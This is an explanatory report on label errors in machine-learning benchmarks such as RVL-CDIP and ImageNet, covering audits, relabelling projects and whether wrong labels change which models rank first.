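Developers usually hold out a validation set, separate from the training and test sets, to choose settings or decide when to stop training. Stopping at the right time matters when labels are noisy, because networks tend to learn the general pattern first and memorise individual errors later. Validation scores only have to put the candidate settings and stopping points in the right order, so label errors that lower every score do little harm if the order stays the same.

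Chen and colleagues prove that a noisy validation set can do this job if errors depend only on the true class and the right label stays the most common one in every class, the same two conditions as in their ceiling result. They also give a bound for small samples. With 1,000 noisy items, a given model's score has at most a 1% chance of exceeding its expected value by more than 4.8 points.

In their experiments, the candidates often differed by much more than that. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 after changing 40% of the labels at random, and held out 5,000 equally noisy images for validation. Measured on clean test labels, the network's accuracy was 74.2% at the end of training, but the version with the best noisy validation score reached 90.1%. On Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing photographs with naturally occurring label errors, they compared using 14,000 clean images for validation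 with using 14,000 noisy ones. With ordinary training, the model chosen with the clean set had 69.0% accuracy, and the one chosen with the noisy set had 69.1%.

The theorem covers only the perfect classifier and those close to it, so a validation set that meets its conditions can still rank other models wrongly. Suppose a validation set has two equally common classes, and all labels in the first are right but 40% in the second are wrong. Model A gets every item in the first class right and 80% of the second, for a true accuracy of 90%. Model B gets 85% of the first and all of the second, for 92.5%. Both of Chen and colleagues' conditions hold, and a perfect model would score highest, at 80%. But A scores 78% and B scores 72.5%, so choosing by validation score selects the worse model.

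### When training and test labels share the same errors

The worst case is when the same faulty process produced both the training and test labels, because a model then scores higher by learning the errors. With more training data, the model learns them more thoroughly, and holding out test items does not prevent this.

RVL-CDIP, the benchmark of scanned documents from tobacco lawsuits, is a well-documented example. It has 400,000 pages in 16 categories, with 320,000 for training and 40,000 each for validation and testing. Its makers never published definitions of the categories, so for *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Stefan Larson and Kevin Leach first wrote their own, based on 1,000 pages from each category. Seven undergraduates then spent about two years checking every page against these definitions. The project lead reviewed each label they rejected or were unsure about, and a sample of those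 they accepted.

The team found that 10.5% of the labels were wrong. About 5.2% of pages fitted no category, 3.8% belonged in a different one and 1.5% fitted more than one. Nearly a third of the "letter" labels were wrong, compared with 1.5% of the "resume" labels. Of the mislabeled letters that had a clear replacement label, 84% were memos. These figures depend on where the team drew the boundaries between categories, especially between letters and memos. On a sample of 1,500 pages, agreement between reviewers was substantial but far from perfect (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.74, where 1 is full agreement). The lead checked every label the reviewers rejected but only some of those they accepted, so the review is more likely to have missed errors than to have marked correct labels as wrong.

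LayoutLLM has the best published score on RVL-CDIP, 98.8%, so it disagreed with the reference label on about 480 of the 40,000 test pages. The audit found label errors on 4,317 pages. Even if all 480 disagreements fell on those pages, LayoutLLM must have matched at least 89% of the faulty labels. Some of these matches are harmless because the page fits several categories, including the labeled one. But on the 1,166 pages with a clear replacement label, LayoutLLM must have repeated the wrong label at least 686 times.

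Larson and Leach could not test LayoutLLM, which has no public weights, but they trained other models on the original labels. LayoutLMv3, which reads a page's image, text and layout, gave the test set's wrong label on 75.8% of those 1,166 pages and the right one on 15.7%. By the bias formula from the previous section, this inflates its score by about 1.9 points on the test pages that have a clear label. A much simpler classifier based on word counts gave the wrong label on only 56.8% of the 1,166 pages.

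Some of the learned errors come from features unrelated to the document's content. Most of the archive's placeholder pages, which say the image is not available online, are labeled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels called every such page in the test set an advertisement. The lawyers' identification codes, stamped on about 92% of pages, also hint at the label, because documents with similar numbers tend to have the same one. A classifier given only features of the codes was right 69% of the time. When the team erased the codes from the test pages, image models lost 2 to 4 points on pages with a clear label but 12 to 18 points on the rest, where the content gave little support for the recorded label.

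#### Near-duplicate pages

RVL-CDIP also has many near-duplicates across its splits, such as two scans of the same page or the same form with different details filled in. For each test page, Larson and Leach used an image model to find the ten most similar training pages, then compared the visual details and text of each pair. They found a match for 35.2% of test pages. On pairs they had judged by hand, the method made no false matches but missed about one in six real ones, so the true share is probably higher. The validation set had almost the same rate, 35.4%, which suggests the duplicates are spread through the whole collection and a new random split would not remove them.

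A model can recall a test page if it trained on a duplicate. Models trained on RVL-CDIP scored 1.8 to 4.2 points lower on the test pages without a detected duplicate. Models that had never trained on it did about as well on those pages as on the full test, so the pages were not harder. Duplicates don't seem to be the main way label errors spread between the splits, though. Of the pages with a faulty or uncertain label, 28% had a duplicate, compared with 36% of correctly labeled pages.

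#### Fixing everything together

The next table shows accuracy, in percent, as Larson and Leach repaired the benchmark. The last two columns use 1,002 mostly newer documents from other sources, which have no lawsuit codes.

| Model | Original benchmark | Corrected test labels | Corrected training labels too | All defects fixed | Newer documents, original training labels | Newer documents, corrected training labels |
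|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (image) | 89.3 | 90.2 | 92.8 | 90.2 | 61.4 | 73.1 |
| DiT (image) | 92.8 | 93.1 | 95.9 | 94.3 | 71.2 | 86.9 |
| BERT (text) | 92.3 | 93.1 | 95.7 | 93.4 | 86.6 | 91.7 |
| LayoutLMv3 (image, text and layout) | 94.8 | 94.6 | 97.5 | 96.5 | 83.7 | 97.2 |

"All defects fixed" means that the team corrected the labels, erased the codes and left out test pages with a detected duplicate in the training set. The 13 retrained models scored 0.9 to 2.9 points higher than on the original benchmark. The fixes partly offset each other. For LayoutLMv3, correcting the labels alone added 2.7 points, while removing duplicates took away 1.8 and removing codes 0.3. These effects sum to a gain of about half a point, but making all three changes together added 1.7, partly because the pages without duplicates have more label errors. Adding the separate effects to a published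 score would therefore give the wrong answer.

Correcting the training labels raised the image models' accuracy by 10 to 16 points on the newer documents, compared with at most 4 points on the repaired test set. LayoutLMv3's gain came almost entirely from handwritten pages, where its accuracy rose from less than a third to 93%. The team that corrected the training labels also chose and labelled the newer documents using its own definitions, which may favour models trained on its corrections, but it included only unambiguous examples.

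Shared errors can also be hard to find automatically. Northcutt and colleagues' search method flags labels that conflict with a trained model's predictions. On the RVL-CDIP test set, it found only 10% to 23% of the labels that reviewers had rejected or couldn't settle, and it found the fewest with LayoutLMv3, the most accurate of the models. Supervised models also gain little when researchers correct ImageNet's labels, perhaps partly because they too learned the errors in training.

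### Dividing a checking budget

Test labels are usually worth checking first, because there are fewer of them and no amount of data makes up for their errors. Northcutt and colleagues recommend correcting at least the test set to find out whether a dataset's noise matters. At the same pace as before, the team that reviewed RVL-CDIP would need about ten weeks to check just the 40,000 test pages, plus time to write the definitions.

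In Khan and Misri's experiment, a second language model disagreed with 3.5% of the test labels, or about 37 of 1,065. They estimate that if 3.5% of the training labels were wrong, accuracy would fall by about 0.1 points for random errors and 1.3 points for errors between easily confused options. The same rate of errors in the test set could shift the measured score by up to 3.5 points. Checking the 37 disputed test items is also far less work than checking 2,818 training examples. They estimate that adding another 100 training examples would raise accuracy by only about 0.1 points.

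The checked test items also show whether the training labels need work. A random sample of 1,000 items can estimate a noise rate of 5% to within about 1.4 points and show which classes the annotators confused. If the errors look random, the training labels can probably stay as they are. If the annotators consistently mistook one class for another, as with the memos labelled as letters, the money is better spent on defining the boundary between those classes and relabelling the training examples near it.

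The checker should be independent of whoever produced the labels. In Khan and Misri's data, the same language model wrote and screened the examples, and such screening can't remove mistakes that the model makes both times. Half of the 33 disagreements on multiple-option items involved the same pairs of options that the clean models tended to confuse. Two other easy checks are testing a few models that never trained on the dataset and using a small set of items from a different source. SigLIP 2, an image model with no training on RVL-CDIP, got 54% on that dataset's original test but 93% on the newer documents.

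Correcting only the training labels can make a better model look worse. If a model learns to stop misclassifying memos as letters, it loses a point for every memo still labeled as a letter in the test set. Developers who compare the two versions on the old test could then discard the improved one.

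## Can wrong labels change which model comes first?

Wrong labels can put the worse of two models first, but only if the models behave differently on the mislabelled items. The bias in a model's score, e(s − r), depends on how often it repeats a wrong label (s) and how often it gives the true answer on a mislabelled item (r). Suppose Model 2 is truly better than Model 1 by a margin of d. Model 1 still gets the higher score if

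e[(s₁ − r₁) − (s₂ − r₂)] > d

Here is a case with 1,000 items, 50 of them mislabelled.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on the 950 correctly labelled items | 880 | 885 |
| True answers on the 50 mislabelled items | 15 | 40 |
| Wrong labels repeated on the 50 mislabelled items | 30 | 5 |
| Measured accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| True accuracy | 89.5% | 92.5% |

The bias is 0.05 × (0.6 − 0.3), or +1.5 points, for Model 1 and 0.05 × (0.1 − 0.8), or −3.5 points, for Model 2. That 5-point difference is larger than Model 2's true lead of 3 points, so Model 1 scores 2 points higher. This could happen if Model 1 had trained on data with the same labelling mistakes and Model 2 had not.

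Wrong labels can reverse the ranking of two models even if neither model ever repeats a wrong label. If Model 2 is better mainly on mislabelled items, its correct answers there are marked wrong, so Model 1 can score higher. Symmetric noise doesn't cause reversals on average, because it shrinks every gap by the same factor.

Since s − r lies between −1 and 1, the biases of two models can't differ by more than 2e. If 5% of the labels are wrong, they can't reverse a true lead of more than 10 points. They usually don't reverse much smaller leads either, because a mislabelled item only affects the gap between two models if they answer it differently. To find out whether the top two models are in the right order, it's enough to check the labels of the items they answer differently.

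### Errors in ten test sets

Northcutt and colleagues looked for this effect in ten of the most-cited open datasets of the previous 20 years. For each dataset, they used a model to predict the labels of items it had not trained on. They then flagged the least plausible labels using confident learning, a method that compares such predictions with the given labels. Five crowd workers reviewed each flagged item, which counted as a label error if fewer than three confirmed its label. QuickDraw and Amazon Reviews had too many flagged items to check in full, so the workers reviewed samples of 2,500 and 1,000. The human checking cost $1,623.

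| Dataset | Contents | Items | Checked items judged wrong | Estimated noise rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 10,000 | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 classes | 10,000 | 20% | 0.54% |
| 20 Newsgroups | Discussion posts | 7,532 | 88% | 1.09% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 20,371 | 90% | 1.35% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs | 29,780 | 19% | 1.54% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 25,000 | 55% | 2.90% |
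| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 10.0 million | 73% | 3.90% |
| ImageNet | Photographs | 50,000 | 54% | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs, 100 classes | 10,000 | 26% | 5.85% |
| QuickDraw | Doodles | 50.4 million | 75% | 10.12% |

The average estimated error rate is 3.3%. Northcutt and colleagues call it a lower bound because the workers saw only the items that the method flagged. However, the count also includes items on which the workers disagreed. In IMDB, no answer won a majority for 552 of the 725 counted errors. The workers agreed on a replacement label for the other 173, or 0.7% of the reviews.

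#### The 20% figure for ImageNet

To estimate how many errors the method had missed, three of the researchers and an experienced labeller reviewed 1,934 ImageNet photographs, 934 flagged and 1,000 unflagged, without knowing which were which. At least two reviewers judged each photograph, and they discussed the 23% on which they disagreed until they reached a consensus.

They found errors in 16% of the unflagged photographs, which made up 89% of the validation set. The method had therefore missed errors in roughly 14% of all the images. Adding the 6% already found puts ImageNet's error rate at about 20%.

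That figure depends on a broad definition of error. Of the 160 errors in the unflagged photographs, 91 had an original label that was right but another label that fitted too. In another 37, neither of the labels offered was right. Only 32 had a wrong label with a clear replacement. Scaled up to all unflagged images, that would be about 1,400 errors, roughly as many as the crowd workers had found among the flagged ones. Counting only errors of this kind, the error rate is between 5% and 6%.

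### How the rankings changed

Northcutt and colleagues scored 34 pre-trained ImageNet models from the PyTorch and Keras software libraries. Of the flagged test images, they corrected the 1,428 that had a clear replacement label and dropped the 1,488 that did not. The models ranked in almost the same order on this corrected test set as on the original.

The bias formula explains why. The new labels covered only 2.9% of the remaining images, and s − r ranged from −0.47 for the large network NASNet-large to −0.76 for the small network ResNet-18. The errors therefore shifted the gap between any two models by at most 0.9 points, so only models that were already very close could swap places.

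The models ranked very differently on just the 1,428 mislabelled images. This table shows how often the answers of eight of the 34 models matched the original label and the corrected label on those images.

| Model | Library | Matches original label | Matches corrected label | Rank on original labels | Rank on corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet-large | Keras | 19.6% | 66.3% | 1 | 29 |
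| Xception | Keras | 17.7% | 68.3% | 2 | 24 |
| ResNet-152 | PyTorch | 15.3% | 70.5% | 5 | 16 |
| ResNet-50 | Keras | 14.9% | 66.8% | 9 | 28 |
| ResNet-50 | PyTorch | 13.5% | 73.7% | 20 | 2 |
| ResNet-34 | PyTorch | 13.2% | 72.6% | 21 | 5 |
| AlexNet | PyTorch | 11.1% | 59.0% | 31 | 34 |
| ResNet-18 | PyTorch | 6.5% | 82.4% | 34 | 1 |

Here, the model that ranks first on the original labels repeats the most label errors. Even so, NASNet-large gave the corrected label more than three times as often as the wrong one, so the errors lowered its score too, though less than they lowered the other models' scores. The effect disappears if a model gets credit for having the right class among its top five guesses.

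Northcutt and colleagues found a similar pattern in 13 models on CIFAR-10, where VGG-11 beat the larger VGG-19 on corrected labels. But that comparison is based on 18 images, of which VGG-11 got 12 right and VGG-19 got 7.

#### The 9% crossover

Many datasets in practical use have more label errors than ImageNet. To simulate such datasets, Northcutt and colleagues removed correctly labelled images at random, so that the 1,428 mislabelled ones made up a growing share of the test set. Once that share reached 9%, ResNet-18 was more accurate than ResNet-50 on the corrected labels. The larger models still scored higher on the original labels, so a developer who relied on those scores would have chosen the wrong model.

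The 9% figure doesn't hold for large and small networks in general. A model's accuracy on such a mixture is a weighted average of its accuracy on the two kinds of image. For the two networks to tie at 9%, ResNet-50 must have led by only about 0.9 points on the correctly labelled images if it was the PyTorch version, or 1.5 points if it was the Keras version. Larger networks often lead by much more. *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) reported an error rate for ResNet-101 that was 8.7 points lower than ResNet-18's on the whole validation set. With a lead of that size, about 45% of the test set would have to be mislabelled before ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-101.

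### How the flagging model affected the result

A bigger problem with the 1,428 images is that Northcutt and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to find them and to propose the alternative labels. An image was in this set only if the ResNet-50 had flagged its label as a likely error and most of the crowd workers had then preferred the network's label. The ResNet-50 would therefore match almost none of the original labels and almost all of the corrected ones. Any model that makes similar predictions would share some of this advantage on the corrected labels.

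Of the 34 models, ResNet-18 comes closest to that profile. It matched the original labels least often and the corrected labels most often, with a lead of almost 9 points on the corrected labels. ResNet-34, which has a similar design and 16 more layers, scored almost 10 points lower on those labels, but going from 34 to 152 layers lowers the score by only another 2 points. A steady effect of size would not produce such uneven drops.

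Other results also conflict with the idea that smaller models do better on these images. AlexNet and two versions of SqueezeNet, all much weaker than the newest networks in the comparison, came last on the corrected labels. PyTorch's version of ResNet-50 ranked 2nd and Keras's ranked 28th, although they have the same architecture. The top 12 models were all from PyTorch. How each library's developers trained the networks and prepared the images seems to have mattered at least as much as size.

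It's hard to tell how much the flagging model influenced the results. None of the 34 models matched more than 82.4% of the corrected labels, so the ResNet-50 that flagged the images was apparently neither of the versions compared. The method was unlikely to flag a label error when its own ResNet-50 also predicted the wrong label. Those errors are missing from the 1,428 images, which probably makes ResNets look better than they would on a complete set.

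Northcutt and colleagues did not determine the cause. The larger models may have learned errors from the training labels, or their designers may have tuned them to the errors in the validation set. The larger models may also be more sensitive than smaller ones to any change in how the test images are labelled.

RVL-CDIP supports one part of the finding, that a more accurate model can repeat more of a benchmark's wrong labels. People checked every page, with no model flagging pages for review. The most accurate model the auditors trained repeated more of the wrong labels than a simple word-count classifier did, but it still ranked first after the auditors corrected the test labels.

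#### Checks that don't rely on one model's suggestions

In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, people instead judged whether each model's answer fitted the picture. Counting the answers they accepted as correct lowered ResNet-18's error rate from 31.4% to 17.9% and ResNet-101's from 22.7% to 9.5%, so the larger network's lead barely changed. However, people reviewed only answers that conflicted with the original label, so a model that repeated a wrong label was still marked correct.

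Taking suggestions from several models can also reduce the bias. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) combined the original label with the predictions of six models chosen for their variety, which gave people about seven candidates per image to judge. A model that resembles one of the six has less of an advantage than it would if a single network had supplied every correction.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, checked ImageNet-Hard against labels from a project in which people marked every object in each photograph from scratch. ImageNet-Hard is a set of images that an older model called CLIP had misclassified under all 324 ways of cropping them. Of the images that came from ImageNet, 32% had no correct label. Guo then compared how 103 models ranked before and after accepting only the classes that people had found in each image.

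Even with a third of the labels wrong, the order was mostly the same. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.93, meaning that only about 3.5% of all pairs of models swapped order. Models in the top ten moved by up to two places, far less than a fall from 1st to 29th.

The corrections did change a comparison between two kinds of model. Guo examined 22 models that had learned to match images with text and had not trained on ImageNet's labels. They scored 3.7 points below what their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet predicted when graded on the original labels, and 2.1 points above it when graded on the corrected ones. That suggests some of their apparent weakness came from not sharing ImageNet's labelling habits. But on the half of the benchmark with human corrections, they only improved from 12.5 points below the prediction to 8.4 below. For the rest, two AI judges chose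 among classes that an image-text model had helped suggest, which could favour models of that type just as the ResNet-50 may have favoured ResNets.

### Evidence that rankings are usually stable

Researchers often test a ranking by adding random errors to the labels. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this for a benchmark that measures whether language models resist harmful requests in ten countries. GPT-5.2 judged the responses and agreed with human reviewers on 83% of attempts to get harmful answers and 88% of questions about cultural sensitivity. Across 1,000 simulations with randomly flipped verdicts, the rank correlation with the original order was between 0.933 and 0.975, where 1 means an identical order.

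*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) reports similar results from a simulation on a test of when language models decide to act. The researchers randomly altered annotations at the error rate they had observed, and repeated this 300 times. The rankings hardly changed, with correlations above 0.98, even though the errors shifted every model's measured threshold for acting in the same direction. One model's threshold was close to zero, and the shift changed its sign.

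These simulations are weak evidence against reversals, because random errors don't favour any particular model. Stronger evidence comes from comparing datasets with different kinds of label error. *ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) introduced a dataset as large as ImageNet but as different from it as possible in other ways. Its images came from the web and were chosen by how well the surrounding captions matched the class, without the human checking used for ImageNet's labels. When the main architectures of the ImageNet era were trained on it, they ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, and their gains over earlier models were similar on both datasets.

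If ImageNet's particular label errors had determined the order of the models, a dataset with different errors should have produced a different one. But the experiment can't rule out a bias common to both datasets. In each dataset, the training and test labels came from the same source, so if larger networks are generally better at learning label errors, they would have had an advantage on both.

#### Hardt's argument about rankings

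Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems argues that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks. A model's accuracy often changes from one dataset to another, even a similar one, but the order of models usually stays the same. For example, models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet. His group's page, *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes noisy labels as "not a problem for reliable benchmarking".

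That is too strong as a general rule. It refers to Dorner and Hardt's theorem about two binary classifiers, which doesn't cover label errors that fall mainly on items only the better model gets right, like those in the example at the start of this section.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* distinguishes using a benchmark as a compass, to show which model is better, from using it as a certificate, to show how good a model is. Each use needs its own evidence. The ImageNet evidence mostly supports using benchmarks as a compass. Model rankings also stayed stable after the correction of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

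Hardt doesn't extend the argument to today's language models. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he believes benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable. One difficulty is that developers train language models on huge amounts of web text, and some models will have seen more material similar to the test than others. Another is that benchmarks often combine many tasks into a single ranking, so adding weak models to the comparison can change the order of the strongest ones.

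Correcting a benchmark can also change the order of language models. Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025) reports an example from Truong and colleagues in which DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last before a benchmark's revision and second after it. Many of the faults that Truong and colleagues found were in the grading, as in GSM8K. A grader that is too strict about format can repeatedly mark one model's correct answers wrong because of how they are written, while a model that uses the expected format loses no points. Such grading faults are much more likely to change a ranking than the same number of random mistakes in the answer key.

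## What has relabelling ImageNet shown?

About one in eight labels in ImageNet's validation set is wrong, and a third of the photographs show objects from more than one class. Correcting the labels raised the scores of general-purpose models by five or six points but barely raised the score of the best model trained on ImageNet's own labels.

### One label per photograph

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) sets out the rules of the yearly competition that made ImageNet a standard benchmark. Each photograph has exactly one reference label out of 1,000. Crowd workers only confirmed the search term that had found the photograph, so the label means only that the object is somewhere in it. A model can therefore be marked wrong for naming another object that is plainly visible.

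*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) describes a photograph labelled "desk" that also shows a monitor and a coffee mug, which have their own classes. Another is labelled "picket fence", but the fence is in the background behind a groom and a gown.

Some objects also fit two classes. Any African elephant with tusks also belongs to the class "tusker". "Sunglass" and "sunglasses" are separate classes with indistinguishable pictures, and so are "laptop" and "notebook". Russakovsky and colleagues had tried to prevent overlaps by choosing classes so that none was a subtype of another in WordNet, but this method ruled out only the overlaps that WordNet records.

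The organisers partly allowed for these problems by giving each model five guesses per photograph. But Shankar and colleagues point out that ImageNet has five kinds of turtle, so a model can be sure of getting a turtle photograph right by guessing all five.

A model that gets one guess per image scores higher if it learns which of several correct labels ImageNet tends to use. Most photographs of desktop computers also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. *Are we done with ImageNet?* calculates that a model choosing at random among the correct labels would match the reference label on about 30% of these photographs. Noisy Student, one of the best models of 2020, matched it on 71%.

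### The relabellings of 2020

*Are we done with ImageNet?* used six models to suggest labels for ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Researchers at Google and DeepMind chose the six from a pool of 19 because their suggestions covered 97% of the labels that five experts had given to 256 images. All six models agreed with the original label on 25,111 of the validation images, and the researchers kept those labels without human review. Five crowd workers judged the suggestions for each of the remaining images.

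The result, called ReaL, has 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The researchers dropped the other 3,163 images because no suggested label for them was kept. Since all six models had trained on ImageNet's labels, any error that all of them had learned remained in the new labels.

Measured against ReaL, the original labels are 90.0% accurate. Noisy Student and another model, BiT-L, both reached 90.5%, so their answers matched what people see slightly better than the original labels did. Gains on the original labels had also become less meaningful. Each extra point on them went with 0.86 of a point on ReaL among the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 among the stronger half.

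Shankar and colleagues instead used three experts, who spent three months judging all 182,597 distinct answers that 72 models had given on 40,683 photographs. Half of the photographs came from ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, a newer test set built the same way. The experts found that 18.2% of the ImageNet photographs had more than one right label. Giving credit for any right label raised the median model's score by 8.9 points but changed the order of the models very little. The models dated from 2012 to 2018, which may be why the study did not find the weakening link between original and corrected scores that appeared when newer models were tested with ReaL's labels.

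The researchers also tested themselves on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The best of the five trained people got 97.3%, and the best model got 95.5%. All five people did better than the models of 2015, the year claims of superhuman accuracy on ImageNet began.

### Checking the best models' mistakes

By 2022 the best models disagreed with these improved labels on only a few hundred images, few enough for experts to examine every one. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) studied a model with three billion parameters that scored 96.3% on Shankar and colleagues' labels and made 676 apparent mistakes. In 221 of these cases, no earlier model had given the same answer, so nobody had judged whether it was correct.

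A panel of five researchers decided that 298 of the model's 676 apparent mistakes (44%) were not clear mistakes, because the model's answer was right or debatable, or the reference label was faulty. Some decisions took research. For example, the model had called a yellow car a taxi, and the panel confirmed this by recognising a bridge in the background and looking up what that city's taxis looked like. The corrections raised the model's measured accuracy to 97.9%.

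The panel then reviewed 198 previously unjudged answers from a second model and found that 92 were right or had a problematic label. This model scored 98.6% on the photographs that Shankar and colleagues had used to test people. The best person scored 97.4% with the updated labels, so people no longer led.

Many of the remaining mistakes were real, however. The panel classed about 40% of the first model's 378 confirmed errors as major, meaning obviously wrong to someone who understood the classes. In one major error, the model labelled a piece of dough as a jigsaw puzzle.

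Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed only the answers that conflicted with the labels, so models kept credit for any answers that matched a wrong label. Their figures are therefore better evidence of how many apparent mistakes were correct answers than of the models' true accuracy.

Vasudevan and colleagues also found that 797 validation photographs have exact copies in the training set, all with different labels there. The makers of ImageNet had apparently removed duplicates within each class but not between classes. For the photographs that had a full set of correct labels, about two thirds of the training labels were also correct, which suggests that the choice of a single label was often arbitrary.

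### ReImageNet

All these projects mainly asked people to judge labels that models had suggested. For ReImageNet, published in August 2026, Volkov and colleagues at the Czech Technical University in Prague had people mark the objects in every validation photograph.

Seven trained annotators worked through the 1,000 classes in 97 groups of related ones, so that they would see easily confused classes together. None of them was an expert on the classes that are hardest to tell apart. Before labelling a class, they wrote a definition based on its pictures, because the official names were often misleading. The "tiger cat" class, for example, contains striped house cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers.

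For each photograph, software suggested up to five boxes around possible objects, and OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with text, suggested 20 classes. The annotators, who could use or ignore these suggestions, drew a box around each object and chose its class. They could also mark an object as a reflection or as a toy or drawing. The researchers regularly gave several annotators the same pictures to see whether their labels matched.

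At first, annotators were supposed to label every visible object, even a minivan a few dozen pixels wide beneath a hot-air balloon. The labels then depended on how hard each person looked, so Volkov and colleagues changed the rule to cover only objects that stand out on first viewing.

Some corrections needed evidence from outside the image. One photograph was labelled "Saharan horned viper", a snake that non-experts can barely distinguish from the American sidewinder. A reverse image search traced the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah, so the annotators changed the label to "sidewinder".

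Even trained annotators made many errors. In an earlier relabelling of 625 classes, described in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), Kisel, Volkov and colleagues had their annotators review about 1,500 photographs whose new labels conflicted with both the original label and the answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The annotators saw the competing answers without knowing their sources. In about half of the cases they adopted GPT-4o's answer, either instead of their own or alongside it. The researchers therefore added a second pass over the whole set, with suggestions from models like GPT-4o. This pass was still under way when they published, though they expected only small changes.

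#### What the 12% includes

| Photographs | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One right label, same as the original | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| One right label, different from the original | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several right labels, including the original | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| Several right labels, not including the original | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| No object from any ImageNet class | 1,886 | 3.8% |

The original label is wrong on 6,036 photographs, or 12.1%. Of these, 2,763 have a different single label, 1,387 have several other labels and 1,886 have no ImageNet class. The error rate is about twice the 6% that Northcutt and colleagues found in 2021 by checking the images their model had flagged.

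The 12.1% figure excludes the 15,279 photographs for which the original label is one of several right answers. If those count as label errors, the noise rate is 42.6%. That broader figure depends heavily on how small an object has to be before annotators ignore it. ReImageNet has several labels for 33.3% of photographs, compared with 14.9% in ReaL and 21.6% in the relabelling by Tsipras and colleagues. Volkov and colleagues attribute their higher figure to their original rule of labelling everything.

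### Why models trained on ImageNet gain least

Volkov and colleagues rescored ten models on the 48,114 photographs with at least one valid class, counting any valid label as correct. The table gives the accuracy of five of these models, in percent.

| Model | Type | Original labels | New labels | New labels, wrong original, one right label | New labels, wrong original, several right labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
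| GPT-5.4 | General-purpose | 72.5 | 77.6 | 46.1 | 40.2 |
| Qwen3-VL | General-purpose | 71.0 | 77.0 | 45.7 | 44.1 |
| SigLIP 2 (giant) | Image–text matching | 86.7 | 89.0 | 42.6 | 35.3 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | Trained on ImageNet labels | 89.8 | 90.5 | 36.3 | 31.9 |
| EVA-02 | Trained on ImageNet labels | 91.33 | 91.38 | 35.6 | 29.8 |

On photographs where the original ImageNet label is the only correct one, EVA-02 scores 96.9% and GPT-5.4 scores 80.9%. Where the original label is wrong, GPT-5.4 scores about 10 points higher than EVA-02. If these photographs were just harder, EVA-02 should still have led on them. The most likely explanation is that EVA-02 learned some of ImageNet's labelling mistakes in training.

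For the 625 classes, Kisel and colleagues report the share of images that each model got right under both sets of labels, which makes it possible to count the repeated mistakes. Subtracting that share from a model's score on the original labels gives the points it earned with answers that the annotators rejected, and subtracting it from the score on the new labels gives the points it gained from the corrections.

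| Model | Points lost | Points gained | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 5.8 | 5.7 | −0.1 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 5.5 | 6.2 | +0.7 |
| SigLIP 2 (giant) | 4.5 | 7.5 | +3.0 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 9.6 | +6.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.9 | 10.8 | +7.9 |

EVA-02's score barely changed because its losses and gains cancelled out. It had matched the wrong label on about 61% of the mislabelled images, compared with about 38% for GPT-4o, partly because GPT-4o matches fewer labels of any kind. Kisel and colleagues also counted every answer as correct on the 4.3% of images with no valid class, which helps the models that had most often missed the original labels. Volkov and colleagues excluded such images, and the general-purpose models still gained 5 to 6 points.

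Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that the suggestions shown to the annotators may also have shifted the new labels towards the answers of image–text and general-purpose models. EVA-02 and EfficientNet-L2 still ranked first and second, but EVA-02's lead over GPT-5.4 shrank from 18.8 points to 13.7.

Some of that lead comes from the test procedure. GPT-5.4 described each photograph in its own words, and software then picked the class with the most similar name. When Kisel and colleagues tested GPT-4o this way, it scored 70.9% on the original labels. Giving it the full list of classes, and using the software only for answers not on the list, raised its score to 76.4%.

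### Errors in test sets derived from ImageNet

Researchers have built many other test sets from ImageNet. Some, such as ImageNet-C, reuse its photographs and labels, so they have the same errors. Others use new pictures but keep ImageNet's classes. Volkov and colleagues estimated the errors in six of these test sets without relabelling them.

One estimate of the label errors in ImageNetV2 uses two models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2, that tend to make different mistakes. When both give the same answer and it conflicts with the label, the label is suspect. But the models are sometimes wrong together. On ImageNet, the answers they shared were wrong 4.74% of the time, according to the corrected labels. On ImageNetV2, they gave the same answer for 6,801 of 10,000 pictures, and it conflicted with the label on 11.15% of those. If the models are wrong together equally often on both test sets, label errors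 account for the difference of 6.41 percentage points, or 436 wrong labels.

| Test set | Pictures | Shared answer wrong on ImageNet (new labels) | Shared answer conflicts with this set's label | Ratio | Estimated wrong labels | Share of test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 4.74% | 11.15% | 2.4 | 436 | 4.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 2.57% | 14.80% | 5.8 | 433 | 5.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 2.97% | 4.99% | 1.7 | 456 | 1.5% |
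| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 4.74% | 13.38% | 2.8 | 2,861 | 5.6% |
| ObjectNet | 18,574 | 5.30% | 8.96% | 1.7 | 436 | 2.3% |
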